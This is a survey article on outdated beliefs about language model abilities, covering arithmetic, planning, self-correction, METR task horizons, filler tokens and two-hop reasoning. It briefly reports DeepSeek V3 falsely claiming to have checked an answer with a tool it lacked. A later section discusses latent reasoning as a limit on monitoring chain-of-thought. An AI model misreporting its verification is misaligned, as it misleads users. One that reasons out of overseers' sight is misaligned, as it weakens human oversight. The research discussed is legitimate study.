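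The 2023 belief that language models are bad at arithmetic still holds for small models. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five open models with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters on 16,991 multiplication problems of up to three digits by four, leaving room only for the answer. Accuracy ranged from 25.0% for Llama 3.2 to 60.8% for the smaller of two Qwen3.5 models. The larger Qwen3.5 model scored 56.4%, and its wrong answers were usually close, with an average error of about 1%. A reader who checks only whether the size looks right will accept such answers.

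### Adding numbers with up to 100 digits

Addition seemed reliable in 2023 because people tested it on short numbers. Bie and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 random problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits. The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They graded leniently, counting a reply as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it. All six models' accuracy still fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

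Most of the mistakes were of two types. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. For 555,555 + 123,456, whose sum is 679,011, it might add 5,555,550 and 123,456 and write 5,679,006. In a close carry error, a column adds up to 9 and the model carries anyway, or it adds up to 10 and the model fails to carry. Without the carry, 11 + 19 comes out as twenty-something instead of 30. The table lists, from lowest to highest, the share of each model's mistakes that Bie and colleagues could explain as one of these two types.

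| Model | Misalignment and close carry errors |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |

Claude Opus 4.1's errors were mostly close carry errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 erred mostly by misaligning the numbers. Some models also produced runaway answers that could be thousands of digits long.

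The misalignments are linked to how numbers are split into tokens. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, so that every token held exactly three digits. When GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 misaligned numbers, they most often shifted one by three places, the length of a full token. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to use one token per digit, usually shifted one by a single place. But they misaligned numbers more often overall. Bie and colleagues suspect that three-digit tokens cause trouble because they are mixed with the shorter tokens left over at the end.

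### How small errors add up

Close carry errors behave much like independent accidents. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, and a sum contains n of them, the chance that it gets them all right is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With ten close carries and a 2% error rate on each, the chance of a correct sum is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Roughly a fifth of the columns in a random sum produce a close carry, so ten is typical for 50-digit numbers. At 100 digits there would be about twenty, and the chance would fall to 67%.

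To test the formula, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many of those carries each model got right before its first mistake. The counts were often close to what independent errors would produce, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models did better than the formula predicts on the last close carry, near the end of the number.

The same reasoning helps explain why multiplication fails at much shorter lengths than addition. The number of columns in a sum grows in proportion to the length of the numbers, but the number of digit products in a multiplication grows with the square of that length, from 16 for two four-digit numbers to 64 for two eight-digit ones. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, estimate the work in a problem by multiplying its total digits by its non-zero digits. For 47 × 36 this gives 4 × 4 =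 16. Accuracy fell steeply as this figure rose and was often near zero above 100, the value for two five-digit numbers without zeros. The same happened when the problem was given as an image or a recording. The models recognized the digits correctly more than 99% of the time, so most errors came from the calculation.

Dziri and colleagues used a version of this argument in 2023 to suggest that transformers might have a built-in limit, and others have extended it to predict that long outputs of any kind must fail. The mathematics is sound for a given model, as long as the model's errors are independent and it does not correct them. But p can change from one model to the next. If a new model gets 0.2% of close carries wrong instead of 2%, the chance of adding the same 50-digit numbers correctly rises from 82% to 98%. The formula explains why longer numbers are harder, but it does not predict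 how long a number the next model can handle.

### Written working and code

Writing out its working lets a model store partial results in the text. In Anand's test, o3-mini set to high reasoning effort multiplied 1,234,567 by 8,901,234 by splitting the second number into 8,900,000 and 1,234. It worked out each product in smaller pieces and added them to get the correct answer, 10,989,169,755,678. At its normal setting, o3-mini used a different split and wrote 98,766 as 100,000 − 234 instead of 100,000 − 1,234, which made its final answer wrong. DeepSeek V3 also got the product wrong, after writing that it had checked it with "a reliable computational tool" that it did not have.

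Training on worked steps already had a large effect in 2023. The 2-billion-parameter MathGLM solved 40.8% of mixed arithmetic problems when trained to give only answers and 93.0% when trained to write out the steps. But each step has to be small enough for the model to do. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a model with about 10.6 million parameters computed individual digit products correctly and added two numbers almost perfectly. It still scored zero on multi-digit multiplication, because its written format required it to add as many as nine numbers in one step.

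Models handle long numbers more reliably when they run code. Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with permission to run programs, and its accuracy did not fall with length as the others' did. It usually wrote a short Python script to do the addition. The few remaining errors came when it did not use the tool or miscopied the result. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models now often use tools for larger calculations, so many users benefit from a calculator without asking for one.

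The Google results are compatible with the perfect scores in Anand's test because the tasks and models were different. In the Google test, models from 2025 and earlier had to give "just the answer" to very long sums. In Anand's, 2026 models did a few much shorter multiplications. *AI-rithmetic* does not report how much hidden reasoning its models did, so it cannot show how well they would add if they worked through every column. GPT-5.5's results suggest that models have improved since, but they come from multiplying numbers of at most nine digits, not from adding 100-digit numbers.

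Whether a developer still needs to give a model a calculator depends on the set-up. A strong 2026 model that can reason or run code rarely needs help with everyday sums. A small model still needs a calculator, and so does any program that requires an exact result from long numbers but has the model answer without showing any working.

### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

Tokens also explain why models miscounted the r's in "strawberry", the best-known failure outside arithmetic. A model receives the word as one or a few tokens rather than ten letters, so to count the letters it must have learnt how each token is spelt. If the model first writes the word out letter by letter, it has separate items to count.

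Counting has improved less clearly than multiplication. The February 2026 survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* concluded that robust counting "remains elusive". Sato found that GPT-5.2, answering directly, gave the wrong answer when asked whether 11000 contains an odd or even number of 1s. In January 2026, the version of GPT-5.2 with built-in reasoning also often misjudged whether a short string of brackets was balanced. "Strawberry" is now a poor test because the example is so famous that a model may have memorised the answer.

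## Planning, self-correction and long tasks after reasoning models

Multiplying long numbers is one example of a task with many dependent steps. In 2023 and early 2024, many researchers and developers believed more generally that language models could not plan, that they could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that small errors were bound to ruin anything long they wrote. Researchers had tested planning and self-correction, but the belief about errors rested mostly on a mathematical argument.

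### Blocksworld

Planning here means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. The standard test is Blocksworld, in which the model rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. A program can check every move, so there is little doubt about whether a plan works.

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) tested the open model BLOOM, GPT-3 and an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 on Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks, and all three did poorly. GPT-4 also failed most of the Blocksworld tests in *PlanBench* (2022), the same research group's collection of planning problems.

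The group kept running 600 of these problems on new models. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that GPT-4 solved about 35% and that the largest Llama 3.1, the best model without built-in reasoning, solved 62.6%. The group also disguised the problems by replacing the words for blocks and stacking with unrelated words, leaving the logic unchanged. With no example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved one of the 600 disguised problems. It still solved only 10% when the prompt explained how to translate the disguised words back. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that such models were recalling plans similar to ones in their training data rather than working them out.

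They tested o1-preview about a week after OpenAI released it. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. Adding a solved example to the prompt lowered its score on the disguised problems to 41.6%. Examples also lowered o1-preview's accuracy on medical questions. In another version, with random strings in place of the names, it solved 37.3%, while earlier models had solved none. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a follow-up, reported a similar gap in another domain, with 94% of ordinary problems solved and 52% of disguised ones.

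The belief that language models can't reliably solve small Blocksworld problems therefore became outdated on 12 September 2024, and researchers detected the change about a week later. The paper's title still says that language models can't plan because Valmeekam and colleagues classify o1 as a different kind of system, a "large reasoning model". Under that definition, no reasoning model could disprove the claim that language models can't plan.

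Of 110 larger problems, which needed at least 20 moves, o1-preview solved only 23.6%. When problems were changed to make the goal impossible to reach, it correctly labelled the problem unsolvable 27% of the time and wrote out a full, necessarily wrong plan 54% of the time. A hundred problems cost $42 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4. Fast Downward, a classical planner (a program that searches through possible sequences of actions), solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

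### Language models against planning programs

As of July 2025, the classical planner Fast Downward still outperformed language models. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) tested nine models in five domains, and even the best did not plan robustly.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested newer models on much harder problems. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools. Each prompt contained a formal description of the task, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. A separate program checked the plans. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task. The table shows how many tasks each system solved, first with normal names and then with random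 strings replacing those names.

| System | Normal names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

The planner Scorpion Maidu won one of the competition's tracks in 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over it is narrow and depends on the choice of domains. In Childsnack, Gemini solved 44 of 45 tasks and the planner solved 23. Without that domain, the planner would lead by 211 tasks to 201. Gemini did best where the same pattern of actions repeats, but in Rovers it solved about half as many tasks as the planner.

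The random names test the old explanation that models only recall familiar plans. GPT-4.1's results fit that explanation, since it lost every task when the names changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 14 tasks. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure alone, so memory may have helped there. But in the four domains it never recognised, it lost only seven of 141 tasks.

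The belief still holds mostly for computing requirements and guarantees. The planners run on one processor core and usually finish in seconds, while the language models need large clusters of specialised chips. Corrêa and colleagues also accepted any valid plan, but classical planners are still clearly better at finding the shortest one.

### A sliding puzzle without tools

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, November 2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. It tested four models, without letting them run code, on 50 random 8-puzzles, in which the player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid with one gap until they are in order. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% when the prompt contained three examples of a simple search method. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most one puzzle with any prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B solved none.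 Most failed attempts included an illegal move, which means the model had lost track of the board.

The researchers then removed that difficulty. A program gave the model the previous move and a list of legal moves, the model chose from the list, and the program updated the board and prompted it again, up to 50 times. No model solved any puzzle, and GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position every time.

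This is weaker evidence against planning than it looks. Each request showed the model only the current board and one previous move, so it could not see the other positions it had visited or the moves it had planned next. A planner that found the shortest solution at every request would still have succeeded, because its first moves would always bring it closer to the goal. The result shows that the models were not finding complete solutions each time, but not how well they plan when they can keep a plan.

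The difference from the competition tasks probably comes from the kind of problem. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put all the blocks on the table and then built the goal from scratch, which takes more moves than necessary but hardly any search. The 8-puzzle has no method that simple, and a player often has to move a correctly placed tile out of the way. Schepanowski and Ling tested only one kind of puzzle and did not include the Gemini 3 models, so their study can't establish how far the weakness extends. It does show that "models can now plan" overgeneralises as much as the claim it replaced.

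### Asking a model to check its answer

Many prompts from 2023 ended with a request to review the answer and fix any mistakes. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested this kind of request in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They asked a model a question, then told it to find problems with its answer and to answer again in light of those problems. The prompts didn't indicate whether the first answer was right.

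On GSM8K's word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after it reviewed its own answers once, and to 89.0% after a second review. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% over two rounds. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, because being asked to find problems in its answers led it to replace correct ones with other plausible options.

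Huang and colleagues found that some earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction because their experiments used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. The model got another try only when its answer was wrong, so it could never change a right answer to a wrong one. With this help, GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K rose to 84.3%.

A general request for review is also more likely to hurt than help when a model is already accurate. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 200 of the word problems, and it got 191 right at first. If reviewing had made one in 20 of those answers wrong, the score would have fallen even if the review had also fixed all nine mistakes.

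Reinforcement learning changes this because it favours checks that fix more mistakes than they introduce. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the intermediate model described earlier, with rewards for correct final answers and for putting its working in the required format. A habit of needless second-guessing would have lowered those rewards. DeepSeek gave the model no examples of how to check a solution, but during training its working grew longer, and it began to go back over earlier steps and try other approaches. In one algebra problem it stopped partway, wrote "Wait, wait" and reworked the solution from the start. Its accuracy on the AIME mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

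The rise in accuracy does not show how much checking helped, since the model also learnt to do more of everything else. Still, the belief that a model needs outside feedback to correct its reasoning is out of date for mathematics. Huang and colleagues' narrower finding, that asking GPT-4 to doubt a finished answer does harm, was correct. Reasoning models do not contradict it, because they check their work before they answer.

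In the 8-puzzle study, models still failed to catch some of their own mistakes, often presenting a sequence of moves as a solution even though it contained an illegal move. After a failure, the researchers gave the models up to three more attempts, starting from the last legal position. When the researchers also described the mistake and gave the length of the shortest solution, GPT-5-Thinking's best score rose from 30% to 68%.

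Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its best score, 18%, when it was told nothing about its mistake. Schepanowski and Ling credit the extra attempts and the saved progress. But even then, a program did the part of self-correction that the models were failing at, by finding the illegal move and restoring the board to the position before it. Agents also still tend to overrate their own finished work.

### The argument that errors must accumulate

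In talks from early 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the best-known version of the argument about long outputs. He concluded that models that write one token at a time are "doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix them.

The argument assumes that every new token has some chance of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, and that this chance is about the same for every token and independent of what came before. It also assumes that a text cannot return once it has left that set. If so, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially with length, by the same formula as for carries in a long sum. At an error rate of 1% per step, a model would complete 200 steps correctly only 13% of the time.

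The argument wrongly assumes that a text cannot recover from an error. That would be reasonable if every token were part of the answer, as it is when a model writes down a long sum directly. But when a model reasons in writing, it can reject a wrong step in a later sentence and still reach the right answer. Suppose it has a 1% chance of making an error at each step and repairs 95% of its errors. The chance of an unrepaired error is then 0.05% per step, and the model completes 200 steps successfully about 90% of the time. The table gives the chance of success for other repair rates, with the same 1% chance of error.

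| Errors repaired | 200 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 37% | almost 0% |
| 80% | 67% | 2% |
| 95% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 98% | 82% |

Repair only moves the exponential decline to longer tasks, so a model that copes well with 200 steps may still fail at 2,000. If checking also spoils one correct step in a thousand, the 90% in the table drops to about 74%. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4 in 2023 did more harm than good when it reviewed its own work, which mattered so much for long tasks because the damage accumulates with each step.

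The assumption of a constant error rate is doubtful too, since some steps are much harder than others. Every step does carry some risk, but the argument has no force without a figure for that risk. Several of the plans that Corrêa and colleagues checked were longer than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a task about elevators. A model would need an error rate below about 0.04% per step to have even a 50% chance of writing a plan that long without a mistake. One success doesn't measure that rate, and elevator plans are repetitive, but an error rate of 1% per step would have made the plan practically impossible.

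### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, more directly measures how well models do long tasks. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Agents then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success on a task from how long the professionals took. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run by itself. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people.

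In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR measured models by their time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizons of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR attributed the growth to better reasoning and tool use, and to "greater reliability and self-awareness in task execution". The horizon for an 80% chance of success was about one-fifth as long.

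Progress then sped up. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. That is about 14 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon a year earlier. Doubling every seven months would have multiplied it by only a little more than three. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

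The individual figures are also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from under two hours to over 20 hours for Opus 4.5, and from 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The strongest models now complete most of the tasks, and few are long enough to tell these models apart. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

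The growth rate is more dependable than any one horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could more than double or halve the horizons. An extra minute of human time also doesn't always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

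METR's data also suggest that whether GPT-5 completes a long task depends mostly on the task, not on random slips along the way. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If random slips caused its failures, it should succeed on about half of its attempts at every task near its two-hour horizon. METR usually runs each task six times, and six attempts with even odds would all have the same result only 3% of the time.

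An agent that runs its program and reads an error message is getting the kind of outside feedback that Huang and colleagues withheld, so these results do not show that agents correct themselves without it. Their findings and METR's are compatible, and a developer deciding how much to delegate needs to know which of the two tests the job resembles.

### Tasks that no program can grade

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and automatic grading, and most jobs have neither. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The trend continued on tasks that a program can check. But when models had to design new tests of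 AI systems, METR's staff found none of the tests useful, though the models had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer ones such as Opus 5.5.

Companies' records of real work show the same unevenness. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as described in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

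Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that METR's chart misleads people about ordinary work. Naam estimates that by METR's measure the best models of September 2026 would complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. That is 133 times the figure from inside OpenAI, which works out to about 12 minutes. The 26.7 hours is extrapolated from a different index of ability rather than measured by METR, so the ratio depends on the accuracy of the extrapolation. The direction of the gap is much better supported, since METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program does the scoring.

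### Workarounds built on the old expectations

Developers who expected in 2023 that models couldn't plan or find their own mistakes had good reason to give those tasks to separate programs. For planning, Valmeekam and colleagues recommended having the language model translate the problem into a formal language that a planner could solve. In the set-up they call LLM-Modulo, the model proposes a plan, a checker tests it, and the model tries again until the checker accepts one. This solved 82% of a subset of their Blocksworld problems before o1 existed.

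Other workarounds added an external search. In Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method, the model suggests several next steps, and the surrounding software explores the most promising branches and can return to an earlier one. This makes sense if the model never backtracks on its own. Splitting a job into short pieces and checking each one likewise makes sense if errors accumulate and nothing corrects them.

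A reasoning model now does some of this proposing, rejecting and backtracking as it reasons, and software that takes over the search can interfere. In the 8-puzzle study, the program was meant to help by prompting the model for one legal move at a time, but this also broke up the model's plan.

The case for using checkers has held up better than the case for external search. A checker that accepts only valid plans can guarantee that a plan is valid, which no language model can do by itself. Corrêa and colleagues still needed a checker to find out which of Gemini's plans worked. Using a planner also remains sensible when someone can state the problem formally.

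## Beliefs about what models can do without written reasoning

A reasoning model does much of its planning in writing. Many researchers believed that models could do little without written reasoning. In experiments that supported this belief, adding meaningless text before the answer did not help models, and models often failed to combine two facts they knew unless they wrote down the intermediate step.

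Whether models can reason without writing out their steps matters to AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend. If a model has to write down any difficult thinking, people can check it by reading the text. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) point out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that such monitoring is reliable only if models cannot do equally well by reasoning internally.

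### How filler text could help

Filler is irrelevant text placed between a question and its answer, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300. It seems useless because it is the same for every question and so contains no information about any of them.

A language model does calculations for every token it reads, including filler tokens such as dots. It passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and at each layer the calculation for one token can use results from earlier tokens. The calculations at the dots can therefore use the question, and the answer can use the results from the dots. This works only if the dots come after the question, since a token cannot use anything that follows it.

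Filler text lets a model do more calculations in parallel, but not a longer chain of them, because the number of layers limits the chain's length. Written reasoning extends the chain because each word is fed back in at the first layer.

Euclid's method finds the greatest common divisor of 48 and 36 by dividing 48 by 36, which leaves 12, and then dividing 36 by 12, which leaves nothing, so the answer is 12. The second division needs the remainder from the first. A model that writes dots instead of reasoning could test 2 at one dot, 3 at the next and so on up to 36, then pick the largest number that divides both. This takes more work but fewer steps in a row, because the tests don't depend on each other.

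*Thinking Without Words* (2026) cites several papers in which extra tokens expand the range of problems a transformer can solve. Ordinary training does not necessarily teach a model to use such filler tokens, even if the model could.

### The experiments of 2023

A row of dots did not help Google's LaMDA in 2022. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues replaced the written reasoning of commercial models with dots and again found no benefit, as Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) recount in *Reading Between the Dots*. In 2024 Jacob Pfau and colleagues got small transformers to use dots, but only by training them on a suitable task with solutions that split into parallel parts.

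In another 2023 experiment, researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had models write filler before answering. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did not improve. GPT-4 showed no clear trend on greatest common divisors, but it gained about 10 percentage points on GSM8K's word problems, and a second prompt gave a similar result. Nobody could explain why filler helped on GSM8K in particular. OpenAI had included some GSM8K problems in GPT-4's training, which made the gain harder to interpret. People usually concluded that models could not use filler without special training.

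### Greenblatt's re-test

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tested 17 models with filler tokens in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. Greenblatt also gave these models and four older ones prompts that stated the problem several times.

The main test had 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from American middle-school contests and Hungarian high-school ones. Better-known contests were unsuitable because Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to have memorised their problems. It solved 80 to 90% of them without reasoning, regardless of difficulty. A second test used arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations.

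Each prompt contained ten solved problems and an instruction to reply immediately with only a number. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 300 for the competition problems and from 1 to 100 for the arithmetic. For Claude models, Greenblatt also began the reply with "Answer:", much like the forced baseline described earlier.

Filler raised Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems from 45.2% to 51.0%, or about 53 more correct answers. A difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a million. Dots and dummy Latin text worked about as well as counting, and so did repeating the problem to state it five times. With five statements of the problem, Opus 4.5 could answer immediately that there are 105 ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. But it solved 90.6% of the problems when it could reason first, so filler provided only a small part of the improvement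 that written reasoning did.

The table gives the results with and without filler for some of the models.

| Model | Competition, no filler | Competition, filler | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 46.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 44.0% | 44.0% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1% | 53.3% | 53.2% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.1% | 43.2% | 56.8% |
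| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2% | 30.4% | 16.7% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 25.0% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9% | 20.4% | 15.7% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 18.4% | 15.0% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.9% | 10.5% | 10.3% |

Newer models did not always benefit from filler. GPT-5.1, which came out after Opus 4, gained nothing, and GPT-5.2's gains were small enough that chance could explain them. But GPT-5.2's arithmetic score rose from 25.0% to 33.3% when the prompt stated the problem ten times, so it could evidently use repetitions of the problem but not filler.

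Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score fell by more than 21 points with filler but rose to 68.3% with ten repeats. The scoring may explain the drop. Users cannot switch off this model's reasoning, and in a later test Greenblatt counted any Gemini reply that included reasoning as wrong. If the arithmetic test used the same rule and the filler made Gemini reason more often, its score would fall even if its ability had not changed. Filler can also disrupt the form of a reply. Baherwani and colleagues found that lists of animals or fruits cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score to almost zero because the model stopped giving short answers.

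### Was it the wording of the prompt?

Greenblatt told the model in the prompt that the filler was there "to give you extra space to process the problem". A reader suggested that this sentence might be causing the gain by hinting that a correct answer was expected. Greenblatt tried several variations of the prompt with Opus 4.5 on the competition problems.

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler and no explanation | 45.2% |
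| Filler with the explanation | 51.1% |
| Filler without the explanation | 50.4% |
| Filler described as "distractor tokens" | 51.1% |
| The explanation, but no filler | 45.8% |

The score depended on the filler and barely on the sentence. This answers the objection for Opus 4.5, the only model Greenblatt checked. It doesn't show what the model does with the filler, which researchers can examine only in models whose internal calculations they can see.

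Brauer and colleagues did this with two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In one task, the models had to add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The first number tended to appear in the calculations at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the total just before the answer. When a model got a sum wrong, usually both numbers appeared but the total did not.

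To check that the model relied on these calculations, the researchers copied those at the dots from one question into another. In a task that involved adding a given number to a single fact, this moved the first question's answer from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidate answers to the second question. The model gave that answer 13% of the time.

Filler also helped more on some of these tasks than on Greenblatt's. DeepSeek V3 solved 31.1% of small systems of equations without filler and 61.0% with it. Filler placed before the question had no effect, as the theory predicts.

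But some gains from filler tokens have another cause. Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler tokens in a Qwen3 model from using any earlier text. The filler still improved the model's multiplication when the prompt had no solved examples, so the benefit could not have come from extra work on the question. They suspect the filler changed how the model distributed its attention.

A model may also gain little from filler because it already does well without it. Baherwani and colleagues found that on arithmetic like Greenblatt's, GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% without filler and GPT-5.2 scored 23.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61.7% without filler and 91.7% with it. The exact figures for these three models are less certain because the researchers could not write the start of their replies.

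### A change that went unnoticed for 21 months

The oldest model that Greenblatt found to benefit from meaningless or repeated text was Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024. Counting from that release, the belief that models could not use such text had been out of date for about 21 months when Greenblatt published the re-test. Greenblatt regretted that researchers had discovered the ability so long after it emerged.

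That figure is based on repeating the problem rather than adding filler, because Greenblatt had no filler results for Claude 3 Opus. Five copies of the problem raised its score from 19.2% to 21.9%. A gain that large would occur by chance about once in 60 tries, which is not very convincing when 21 models were compared. The evidence is much stronger for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, which improved from 20.9% to 26.1%. Counting from that model gives a lag of 18 months.

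In Greenblatt's test, the oldest models that clearly gained from filler itself date from the spring of 2025, which shortens the lag to between seven and nine months. Older models might have gained too. Anthropic had already withdrawn Claude 3 Opus and three of its successors from public use, so Greenblatt needed a colleague to test them.

If GPT-4's improvement in 2023 was real, the belief was already wrong when people adopted it, the evidence was public, and the lag would be very different. But Greenblatt found no gain for GPT-4 on either set of problems. The tests differed in their questions and in whether the model wrote the filler itself, so Greenblatt's result does not settle whether the 2023 improvement was real.

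Ordinary use would not have revealed the change, since nobody has a practical reason to put 300 numbers after a question. The early failures also discouraged people from trying again. One reader of Greenblatt's results had tried the same experiment a few years earlier without success and was surprised to see it work.

### Combining two facts in one step

"Who is Bob's mother's boss?" is a two-hop question, because it takes two facts to answer. A model that answers without writing anything down first has to identify Bob's mother in its earlier layers and look up her boss in later ones. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* presents evidence that this requires a model to learn each fact twice. A likely reason is that the same fact can come first in one question and second in another, so the model needs it in both early and late layers. If the model writes down the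 mother's name, one copy is enough, because the name goes back in at the first layer and the model can look up her boss in the early layers too.

A model that correctly answers a question requiring two facts may not have combined them, because the answer itself may have been in its training data. To rule this out, Balesni and colleagues trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a place called Showing. When the two facts came from separate documents, the models did no better than chance at naming the birthplace of Russ's spouse without written reasoning, but they answered well when they could write out their reasoning.

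The first version of the study, from November 2024, called this failure the "two-hop curse". The revised version keeps the result but has a more neutral title and concludes instead that language models are "undeniably capable" of combining facts internally. The new evidence came from pairing an invented fact with a real one. For example, Llama 3 8B learnt that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, and then had to answer questions about Scala's history.

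Llama answered about 20% of these questions correctly without written reasoning. It recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have scored about 64% if it had always combined the facts it could recall. It did so less than a third of the time, which is still well above zero. Meta had released the model in April 2024, so the broad claim that models could not combine facts was already false when the curse got its name.

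*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) helps explain why newly taught facts are so hard for models to use. A model that learns from extra training that someone is now a citizen of Japan will answer correctly when asked about the person's citizenship, but when asked who leads the person's country, it may still name the leader of the old one. Shi found that the training had changed the model's output without changing how its middle layers represented the person's country, and the model relies on those layers to get from the country to its leader.

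After ordinary training, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered about 30% of such questions correctly, compared with 51 to 54% for facts they already knew. When Shi also trained the middle layers to represent the new country, the models scored 62 to 71%, so they could already do the second step. This explanation applies to cases where the model already knows the middle fact, like Japan, but not to the experiment in which both facts were invented.

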